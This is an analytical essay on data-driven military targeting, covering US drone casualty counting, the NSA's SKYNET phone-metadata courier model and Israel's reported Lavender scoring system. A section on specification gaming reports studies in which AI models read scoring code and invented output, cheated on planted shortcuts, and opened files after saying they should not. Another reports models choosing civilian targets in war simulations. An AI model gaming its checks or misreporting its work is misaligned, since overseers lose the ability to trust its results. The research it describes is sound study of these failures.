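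Becker and Shane (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that officials presumed dead men of military age were combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. One official argued that innocent neighbours do not hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs.

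That argument is reasonable for men in a truck full of bombs, but the reported rule covered all military-age men in the strike zone. The rule is also hard to reconcile with article 50(3) of Additional Protocol I, under which the presence of some fighters does not deprive a population of its civilian character. Opinio Juris' *Chesney on Attacking Mourners and Rescuers with Drones* (2012) notes that nearly a dozen countries include that provision in their military manuals.

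The worked example illustrates how much such a rule could hide. Suppose, unrealistically, that the army kills everyone the model flags, that all of them are men of military age, and that later evidence shows 5% of the civilians to have been civilians. With the strict threshold, official records would list 98% of the dead as combatants, when the true figure is 67%. With the loose threshold, they would list 95% as combatants, when the true figure is 7.4%. An official reading the records would therefore see little difference between a mediocre list and a terrible one.

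John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in a 2011 speech that a year of strikes had not killed any non-combatants. A senior official told Becker and Shane that the number of civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama was in "single digits." Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe that figure, and some people in the administration raised concerns about the CIA's accounting with the White House. One official said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

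The government has repeatedly denied having such a rule. In a footnote to its May 2013 *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, the White House said that males of military age may be non-combatants and that it did not consider all such males near a target to be combatants. An article on the Airwars website suggested that this might be a major change from the practice reported a year earlier.

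The footnote left open what happened when investigators knew only a dead man's sex and approximate age. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, asked Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, about this at a conference in 2016. Egan answered that being a military-age male was not enough alone to make someone a combatant, either before a strike or in the review after it, and that officials looked at a variety of factors. Savage (2016), in *Brian Egan's ASIL speech and questions about rules for drone strikes*, noted that Egan had not named the factors used in those reviews or said how officials classified a dead man when they had no other information.

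That July, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave a fuller answer in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The official range of 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths included people for whom there was "an insufficient basis" to conclude that they were combatants. If agencies followed that practice, the default was the reverse of the one Becker and Shane described. The Pentagon also told Savage that its post-strike assessments would class people as non-combatants if they merely provided support services to an armed group, without belonging to it or taking part in hostilities (Savage, *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*).

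These statements are good evidence against an automatic rule, at least by 2016. They are weaker evidence that the classifications were accurate, because ODNI did not explain how much information counted as a sufficient basis. It put combatant deaths at 2,372 to 2,581, so officials classified at least 95% of the dead as combatants. ODNI argued that the government had intelligence unavailable to outside groups, and that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. Either could explain part of the gap between official and independent counts, but outsiders cannot check how much.

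Leaked military documents on Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, give some support to the original report. The White House standards did not apply there, and the missions were hunts for particular people, not signature strikes. Over five months, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, and the military labelled all of them "enemy killed in action". Only 19 were "jackpots", the people it had set out to kill. The Intercept's source, who had worked on such missions, said that officers applied the enemy label to unidentified men unless evidence showed otherwise. In the campaign-wide figures that Savage cited to Egan, none of the 219 people given this label was recorded as a civilian or as of unknown status.

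The military could also label a dead man an enemy before confirming who he was. In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts had matched to signals linked to Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military's summary listed him as an enemy killed in action while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending. Five days after the drone strike, NATO announced that a joint Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib the previous day. It remains unclear whom the drone killed.

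The documents also give a "success rate" for the airstrikes of 70%, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions. The calculation leaves out the other people killed. Ground raids over the same period had a success rate of 48%, but they captured 61 people and reportedly killed two. A commander who went by the success rate would have preferred airstrikes. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft, and that raids were safer for civilians than either.

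The Haymaker figures do not show that the other dead were civilians. Many may have been fighters travelling with the intended target. In Popular Science's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle*, participants say they tracked targets along mountain trails and waited until they were alone, though the article also reports that Haymaker killed civilians. They cannot usually have waited for that during those five months, when each airstrike killed almost six people on average. The success rate also did not measure whether the campaign achieved its purpose. In its own assessment, the military rated the loss of key al-Qaeda members in the region as "marginal" and found that airstrikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year.

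### Specification gaming

A drone crew that applies a bad list in good faith makes mistakes wherever the list happens to differ from the law. A system that games its specification seeks out those differences because exploiting them raises its score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that developers or users did not intend.

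A developer might train targeting software by rewarding it whenever an officer approves its recommendations. If the software recommends armed men because the developer defined armed men as fighters, the criterion is at fault. If it learns that officers approve more strikes when the file omits the children in the house, and starts omitting them, it is gaming the specification. Correcting the definition of a fighter would solve the first problem but not the second.

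*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how language models behave when developers optimise them against a learned score. It did not account for deliberate manipulation of the proxy because it considered the models not powerful enough for it. Current models are powerful enough to do this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave frontier models eight tasks that offered an unintended route to a high score, and every model took that route at least sometimes in most of the tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that one file was empty. It read the scoring code, which checked only the format of its answers, and invented a summary. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

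*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in ten kinds of task, most of which contained a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file with the coordinates of a photograph that the agent was supposed to locate by eye. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next command.

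High scores can also hide failure when nobody has deliberately built in a way to cheat. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models playing simple text-based games earned high visible rewards while failing hidden safety objectives that the researchers scored separately. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models did not correct this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before encountering the safe one.

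It is less certain how often models do this outside purpose-built tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier studies including a 2025 experiment on reasoning models, treats the capability as established and behaviour under natural conditions as the main open question. Phan and colleagues found that changing one sentence in a chess task sharply reduced cheating, so results can depend heavily on a test's wording. They also cite an incident in which OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into another company's systems, partly because of reward gaming. No model in these tests had to choose people to attack.

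### Language models choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how language models choose targets. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model played all six countries over 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

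| | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the others to do so at least once, but the differences between models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between conflicts set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

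Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths expected from a strike on each civilian and dual-use target by averaging the deaths in three historical attacks on similar places. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are rough, and Drinkall intends them only for comparing models. The increase suggests that testing a model with a single question could miss behaviour that develops as a conflict goes on.

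The design probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half the available actions were strikes. Strikes on civilians were still a small share of the choices, since the six countries together could take up to 252 actions in each simulation. He did not run the exercise with human players, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better. One of the categories is debatable, because a commercial airport can become a military objective if an army uses it. Newer models have since surpassed the general-purpose ones he tested, and a system adapted for military use might behave differently.

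In the experiment, the list of actions identified some targets as hospitals or refugee camps, and the models sometimes chose them anyway. The models did not have to infer anyone's status from rifles, trucks or phone records, so a more accurate signature would not have prevented those strikes. The experiment also did not test specification gaming, since the models had no flawed score to exploit.

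## A signature learned from phone records: the NSA's SKYNET model

The signatures in the earlier cases were descriptions a person could write down, such as armed men travelling by truck. Analysts can also build a signature without describing it, by giving a computer examples of the people they want to find and having it identify what those people's records have in common. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried this in Pakistan with a programme called SKYNET. One part of the programme searched phone records for couriers carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

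The fullest account of the method is the NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of 20 top-secret slides dated 5 June 2012. The Intercept published them in May 2015 from files that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. A year before the slides were made, US forces had killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, where the CIA had found his house partly by tracking a courier's phone. Anyone hunting al-Qaeda's other leaders therefore had good reason to look for their couriers.

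### From phone records to a courier score

The NSA follows people by their selectors, which are phone numbers and SIM identities. The analysts started with a handful of selectors that belonged to known couriers and looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways. They scanned about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They did not use call chaining, the older technique of following calls outwards from a suspect's phone, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted a known suspect.

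The analysts calculated 80 features for each selector from metadata, which records when a phone made a call, to whom and through which cell tower, but not what anyone said. The features covered daily routine, social contacts and travel. One measure of travel was the number of different cells a phone had connected to, and the known couriers moved around more than typical Pakistani phone users. Another NSA presentation, available in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists signs that the wider programme looked for, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, overnight trips, and journeys from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month.

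The analysts had seven selectors labeled "courier," each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. To test a detector, they trained it on six and scored the seventh, repeating this until each had been held out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This assumption introduces little error, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million selectors were couriers' phones, a random 100,000 would contain only about two.

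The first detector used a centroid, which is an average. Suppose three couriers' phones connect to 30, 40 and 50 cells a week and receive two, three and four calls a day. Their centroid is 40 cells a week and three calls a day. A phone with 38 cells and three calls is close to the centroid and gets a high score, while a phone with five cells and 12 calls gets a low one. The NSA's version worked the same way with up to 80 features.

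However, an average may not resemble any member of the group. If half of the couriers travel constantly and the other half stay at home and swap SIM cards, the centroid falls between the two groups, and the phones nearest to it may resemble neither. The NSA's centroid detector performed poorly. In early experiments, the analysts could set the threshold so that the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both between 10% and 20%. Results were much worse when they compared the couriers with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the better version of the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones, and a version that used only outgoing activity flagged 43%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each phone.

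The analysts then switched to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone connected to more than 25 cells in a week and, if it did, the next might be whether it made fewer than two outgoing calls a day. The computer builds each tree from a random resample of the training phones and considers only a random subset of the features for each question. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike a centroid, a forest can pick up combinations of features and ignore features that don't help.

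This lowered the false alarm rate to 0.18%, while the model still missed half of the couriers. To get more training examples, the analysts searched an archive of NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier" and extracted the phone numbers. They kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these examples reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

They also ran the two forests on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the top scorers were already "tasked", meaning the NSA was already collecting their communications. These figures come from the results table in the NSA slides, except for those in the third column, which come from applying each false alarm rate to all 55 million selectors.

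| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Equivalent in 55 million phones | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, outgoing activity only | 43% | 23.7 million | not given | not given |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
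| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

### What a false alarm rate of 0.008% means

A false alarm rate of 0.008% can still produce far more false alarms than correct matches, because couriers are much rarer than the fighters in the earlier worked example. The number of couriers in Pakistan is unknown, but if there were 100, the best model would flag 50 of them along with about 4,400 other phones.

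| Couriers among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Other phones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 4,400 | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | about 4,400 | 50% |

For a flagged phone to have an even chance of belonging to a courier, al-Qaeda's leaders would have needed about 8,800 couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* used the earlier model's figure of 99,000 false alarms. With that many false alarms, about 0.05% of flagged phones would belong to couriers if there were 100 couriers, and about 0.5% if there were 1,000.

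These results might still be useful to an intelligence analyst. With 100 couriers in the country, a phone picked at random has one chance in 550,000 of being a courier's, while a flagged phone has about one chance in 90. If the next step is to examine a few thousand phones more closely, the model has saved a lot of work, although it has also led the agency to spy on thousands of people who are not couriers. If the flagged people were instead attacked with missiles, about 99 of every 100 would not be couriers. The dispute over SKYNET therefore depends heavily on what the NSA did with the list, because an error rate that can be acceptable for choosing phones to examine would be disastrous for choosing people to kill.

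The analysts concentrated on the top 500 and the top 100 phones, where precision should be higher than among everyone above that threshold. But 500 phones out of 55 million is one in 110,000, and the test used only 100,000 random phones, so it was too small to measure errors at the very top of the list.

Even the figure of 4,400 is uncertain. The slides appear to group the false alarm rates with the tests on 100,000 selectors. If so, a rate of 0.008% means that eight random phones scored above the threshold. Because the count is so small, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3.5 to 16, which corresponds to between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms in the full population.

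### Seven couriers and a search for more

The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. A detector can't miss exactly half of seven phones, so the analysts must have interpolated to reach 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 10% to 82% if the detector caught four of the seven, and about 18% to 90% if it caught three. Varoquaux (2017) warned in *Cross-validation failure* that researchers often underestimate this kind of error. In brain imaging, tests that repeatedly hold out part of a sample had error bars of about ten percentage points even with 100 cases.

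Those intervals are also valid only if the seven phones were a random sample of couriers' phones, but they belonged to couriers the NSA had already found, who may have been the careless ones. Some of the phones may also have been linked. If one courier used two of them, or two couriers travelled together, training on one phone would make the other easy to find. The analysts had also compared several combinations of method and features on the same seven phones, and choosing the best performer tends to exaggerate how well it will do on new cases.

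Using 80 features with so few examples can also produce false patterns. If the population is split at the median of any feature, six unrelated phones have a 1 in 32 chance of all falling on the same side, so about two or three of the 80 features will seem to link the six by coincidence. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, list spurious correlations of this kind among the reasons to doubt that bulk data can identify terrorists. Holding out the seventh phone gives some protection, because a coincidence shared by the other six usually won't help to find it.

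The analysts added more examples to remedy this, but the way they chose them caused problems. A phone number in a report containing the word "courier" might belong to a courier, a relative he phoned or somebody the report cleared. Verhelst and colleagues note that US watch lists contain many people wrongly labelled as threats, and that a model trained on such lists will inherit the errors. The analysts' filter could have removed some irrelevant numbers, but it kept phones that travelled in ways they found interesting, and travel was one of the things the model was supposed to learn about. The filter would have excluded a courier who moved like everyone else and might have kept a taxi driver mentioned in the same report.

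The improvement from 0.18% to 0.008% is still meaningful. As far as the slides indicate, the analysts added the new phone numbers only to the training data and tested the model on the original seven, so the filtered examples did help it find those seven. But the test could not show whether the model had become worse at finding couriers with unremarkable habits, because the original seven may not have included any.

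Mean reciprocal rank, one of the NSA's own measures, got worse when the analysts added the new examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's rank, so a courier in fifth place counts as 1/5. Under the usual definition, a single courier in first place would have made the average at least 1/7, so neither model ranked any of the seven first. The new examples seem to have raised the couriers in the middle of the ranking and lowered those nearest the top. The closing slide combines the better false alarm rate from one model with the better mean reciprocal rank from the other.

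### Whether the NSA tested the model on its own training data

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism of the method in a February 2016 Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to the summary in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. He objected that there were very few known terrorists to train the model on. He also said that if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records, its assessment of the model's accuracy was worthless.

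The second objection is conditional, and the slides contain an answer to half of it. The analysts held out each of the seven couriers before scoring that courier, so they did not test the model on couriers it had trained on. Popular Science describes the same procedure just after quoting Ball's remark.

For the innocent phones, the analysts trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors and reported results for 100,000 test selectors, but it is unclear from the slides whether these were the same phones. If they were, scoring each phone with every tree would make the false alarm rate too low. Each tree in a random forest typically trains on about 63% of the available phones, and a fully grown tree classifies nearly all of those correctly. Most of the trees would already have trained on a given innocent phone, labelled as innocent, so few would vote to call it a courier's. The analysts may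 have avoided this by scoring each phone using only the trees that did not train on it, or by drawing a second random sample.

If the true false alarm rate were ten times the reported one, the model would wrongly flag 44,000 phones, and its precision would be about 0.1% with 100 couriers or 1% with 1,000. The tenfold rate is hypothetical, and nothing in the slides shows that the error occurred. Ball put the criticism more mildly to SC Magazine, saying that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The slides support this milder criticism without assuming a higher false alarm rate.

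### What the tasked phones confirm

In their one other check, the analysts found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already tasked, and they took this as a sign that they were on the right track. A random selection of 500 phones would be expected to include fewer than one tasked phone, so the model had clearly detected something that tasked phones have in common.

It is less clear that the common factor was courier work. The NSA tasks a phone because it wants the owner's communications, which does not establish that the owner has done anything. The chance figure of 0.64 in 500 also implies about 70,000 tasked phones, if the analysts calculated it from the full 55 million, and al-Qaeda's leaders cannot have had anything like that many couriers. The Intercept reported that the part of the list visible on the slide includes people whom the NSA linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban,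 but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist". An intelligence officer who travels often and changes phones might well resemble a courier.

Some of the increase from 5 tasked phones to 21 may also come from the model's training examples. These were phone numbers from NSA reports about couriers, and the agency would probably have tasked them already. If the analysts left them among the 55 million, the model would have ranked them near the top because it had trained on them.

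The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked, and some of their owners may have been couriers whom the NSA had missed. According to one slide, the analysts had discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns. They treated tasked phones as confirmation and untasked ones as discoveries, so no phone on the list could count against the model. Finding out how many of the 479 owners were couriers would have required investigating a sample of them using evidence other than phone records, and the slides contain no results from such a check. They do describe the findings as preliminary, with much left to do.

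### Ahmad Zaidan

The slides give one detailed example of a high score, a phone that probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. It scored highest among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide shows his photograph and his number in a US database of suspected terrorists. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists Al Jazeera as his employer.

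Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. Peter Bergen, a journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997 and had known Zaidan for more than a decade, called him first-class. The slides contain no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

The label probably came from an earlier government file on Zaidan, since the model only produced a score. The Intercept inferred that this file existed because he already had a database number. The analysts showed the file beside the score as an example of what the model could find. If the file was wrong about him, they presented a false alarm as a success, much as an army does when it records a dead civilian as a combatant.

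Zaidan's reporting explains why his phone scored highly. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and written a book about him. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 somebody left another recording at his office gate. In December 2011 Al Jazeera released his oral history of bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan, for which he had interviewed Taliban fighters and government officials. A reporter doing this work has to visit the places that couriers visit, and often has to meet the same people. In a letter of May 2010, bin Laden himself warned that journalists might be under surveillance without knowing it, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera".

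The analysts were looking for phones that behaved like couriers' phones, and Zaidan's met that criterion. A larger sample of couriers or a lower false alarm rate might not have removed him from the list, and a more accurate model of courier-like behaviour could have ranked him higher. To exclude him, analysts would have needed to know why he was travelling, which the metadata did not record. The slide listed his employer, but nobody seems to have treated that as an innocent explanation for his score.

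Article 79 of Additional Protocol I treats journalists working in areas of armed conflict as civilians, provided that they do nothing that adversely affects that status. Interviewing bin Laden and broadcasting his tapes do not count as direct participation in hostilities. If Zaidan's denial is true, he was a civilian who matched the signature because of his work as a journalist.

A real courier would not always be a lawful target either. A man who regularly carries orders for attacks may well have a continuous combat function under the ICRC's guidance, but a man who only takes bin Laden's letters to relatives probably does not. The broader American approach to membership could cover both. Before using a score to justify a strike, an attacker would therefore have to establish who was carrying the phone, whether that person was a courier and what the courier's role was. The model addressed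 only whether the person was a courier, and only by measuring how closely the phone's records resembled those of known couriers.

Zaidan objected to both the surveillance and the label. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, he pointed out that millions of people live in cities such as Faisalabad and Lahore, and asked who had given the Americans the right to follow all of them. He also feared for his life, saying, "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." Syrian state television had also accused him of belonging to al-Qaeda after he reported from a rebel stronghold in 2012. He worried that somebody else might now kill him and the United States would be blamed.

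### Whether the model led to any strikes

The Ars Technica article said in its headline that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, and it connected the model with the deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004. The dates alone make this hard to accept. The slides describe experiments that were still preliminary in June 2012, eight years after the first strike, so these models cannot explain most of the earlier deaths.

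Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian later that month. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, he questioned whether officials had used SKYNET's output to choose targets and, if so, how. Gerwitz (2016) noted in *Bureaucratic Agency* that Robbins also regarded the method as a fairly normal way to sift a large body of data. Gerwitz welcomed the reply because he thought most readers of the original article would conclude that flawed algorithms were directing killer robots.

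Robbins's argument was more convincing. The slides do not mention strikes, and finding couriers is useful for many other purposes. A courier who is left alive can lead analysts to his employer, as bin Laden's did. Just Security also thought it unlikely that the programme selected targets by itself, and much more likely that analysts and commanders considered metadata alongside other kinds of intelligence. Jim Treinen, a security researcher who spoke to SC Magazine, expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts were making the final decisions.

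Metadata in general did contribute to killings. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in May 2014, "we kill people based on metadata." The strike in Takhar, in which special forces followed a phone, shows one way this can happen. A high SKYNET score could have led the NSA to monitor a phone, and that surveillance could have helped put the phone's owner on a target list. This is plausible, but no public document shows that it happened. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used information on the people SKYNET identified.

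If the route existed, the people along it would have needed evidence independent of the model's. The other SKYNET presentation describes a "human in the loop" who reviews travel reports, adds information and sets priorities. The reviewer is supposed to check, for example, whether phones regularly meet at the destination and whether a second phone travels with the suspect's. These checks make sense for investigating a courier, but they use the same phone records as the score. Zaidan travelled to meet people, so he might have looked like a courier on every check. An informant who knew him, or a search for his name, would have provided independent information.

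Just Security saw no reason in the law of war to treat a SKYNET result differently from an informant's report, since both can be wrong and a commander has to decide how much weight to give each. It warned, however, that reliance on metadata might gradually change the legal test from a person's hostile acts to their associations. It also pointed out that governments spend far more on tools for finding targets than on tools for confirming that somebody is a civilian. The designers of the NSA's courier model, for example, used 80 features to look for similarities to couriers, but the slides list none intended to identify reporters, traders or aid workers who travel the same roads.

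Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a kill list. The slides show that analysts singled out Zaidan, a working journalist, as a strong match for an al-Qaeda courier, but nobody has publicly traced a strike to the model.

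## Scoring a whole population: Israel's Lavender system

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who worked on Israeli targeting during the Gaza war. They said that strikes followed directly from a score much like SKYNET's. A machine-learning system called Lavender, they said, rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. According to four of the officers, the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior members.

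In earlier wars, the officers said, the army marked only senior commanders to be killed at home, and built a file of evidence on each. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were. Lavender supplied the names, and about two weeks into the war the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

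Officers who attacked someone from such a list knew the target's name, as in a personality strike, but they attacked because the person's data resembled other people's, as in a signature strike.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. It added that, under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and the expected harm to civilians must be weighed for each strike.

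The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a public talk given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by "Colonel Yoav", who ran the AI centre of the army's signals intelligence unit 8200. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes his description of a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. The Jerusalem Post reported that the steps were to start from a known group, work out its members' close contacts, calculate features, rank the results and set a threshold. Yoav said the new methods had helped produce 200 targets during the ten-day Gaza operation of May 2021. He also said that people made the final decisions, and the talk is not evidence of how officers used such a system after October 2023.

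In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) argued that the two accounts are largely compatible, because the army described how its tools and procedures were supposed to work and the officers described what happened. This argument fits the dispute about human review better than the army's denial that any such AI exists. In a reply to Elliott, a former military lawyer objected to basing an analysis on unnamed sources, whose knowledge and motives readers cannot check.

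The officers also disagree about dates. One, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that tens of thousands of people from Lavender's lists went into the tracking software a few weeks into the war, when ground forces entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior targets came before the army approved automatic use of the lists. The testimony is therefore better evidence of the method than of how many strikes it produced.

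### Learning from a list of known members

Human Rights Watch concluded from Yoav's presentation that the tool in it used "positive unlabeled learning". It believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, so Lavender's use of this method is an inference. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, describes Lavender the same way in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with him and a legal co-author.

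The method suits an army that has a list of known fighters but no list of confirmed civilians. Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are fighters, and the army has correctly listed 3,000 of them. The other 2,297,000 residents are unlabelled, and 27,000 of them are fighters. A model that learns to separate listed people from everyone else estimates how likely a person is to be on the list, not how likely the person is to be a fighter.

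If the listed fighters are a random sample of all fighters, the two probabilities differ only by a constant:

chance of being on the list = c × chance of being a fighter

Here c is the share of fighters on the list, 0.1 in the example. Someone with a 5% chance of being on the list therefore has a 50% chance of being a fighter. But if Gaza had 60,000 fighters, c would be 0.05, and someone with the same 5% chance would almost certainly be a fighter. Without knowing c, an analyst can rank people but cannot turn the ranking into probabilities, and the usual ways of estimating c require further assumptions. A Lavender rating of 80 therefore did not necessarily mean a probability of 80%.

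The assumption of a random sample is also doubtful, because an intelligence agency can list only the people it has noticed, as with the NSA's seven couriers.

Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too harsh on the statistical method, which can work well when the labels are sound and someone checks the results against independent evidence, but it is a fairer description of a system in which people treat an unchecked score as proof.

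Nobody outside the army knows which features Lavender used. The best clue is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a very similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often.

War can make some of these features much less informative. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of fighters and 4% of other people had moved house in the past year, so that a move multiplied the odds that someone was a fighter by ten. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. If 90% of fighters and 60% of other people then moved, the multiplier would fall to 1.5. A model that still used the peacetime figure would overstate the odds for everyone who had moved, including civilians who left because of the army's order.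 It is not known whether Lavender's developers corrected for this.

### From a fighter to a house

According to the officers, the army started with labels for people it believed to be fighters and used them to score everyone else. It then tracked the phones of people with high scores and bombed the houses those phones had entered. Each step replaced the fighter with something easier to find.

Some of the training labels were wrong before any scoring began. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, who fight fires and rescue people. Labelling these workers as militants also endangers other people, because the model then gives higher scores to people whose pattern of calls resembles theirs.

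The scores added further errors. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with one, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A relative or a rescue worker may have been in frequent contact with militants, so accurate records could still lead to a wrong inference, as with the Al Jazeera reporter whom the NSA's model picked out.

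A phone can cause errors at two stages, scoring and tracking. If a man buys a handset that used to belong to a militant, the militant's history may raise the buyer's score. If a correctly identified militant gives his phone to his brother, the score is right but the tracking software follows the brother, an error that a better scoring model would not have prevented. B., a senior officer, said that this second kind of mistake happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's errors.

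American forces had the same problem in Afghanistan. A former drone operator for Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2014) that some Taliban leaders collected the SIM cards at a meeting, mixed them in a bag and handed them out again. Other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends, wives or children. Equipment on a drone could locate a phone to within 30 feet but could not show who was holding it.

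A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that US assessments were "not based on a single piece of information." The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but said that both often relied on NSA data. If both sources follow the same SIM card, the second can confirm where the phone is but not who is carrying it. The operator also said the technique had killed real militants, so this testimony is an argument only against relying solely on phones.

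In Gaza, a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army was using a tool with this function but could not confirm other details. It warned that location estimates from mobile phone masts are too imprecise for targeting strikes, and that Gaza's power cuts and damaged phone network made the estimates even less accurate.

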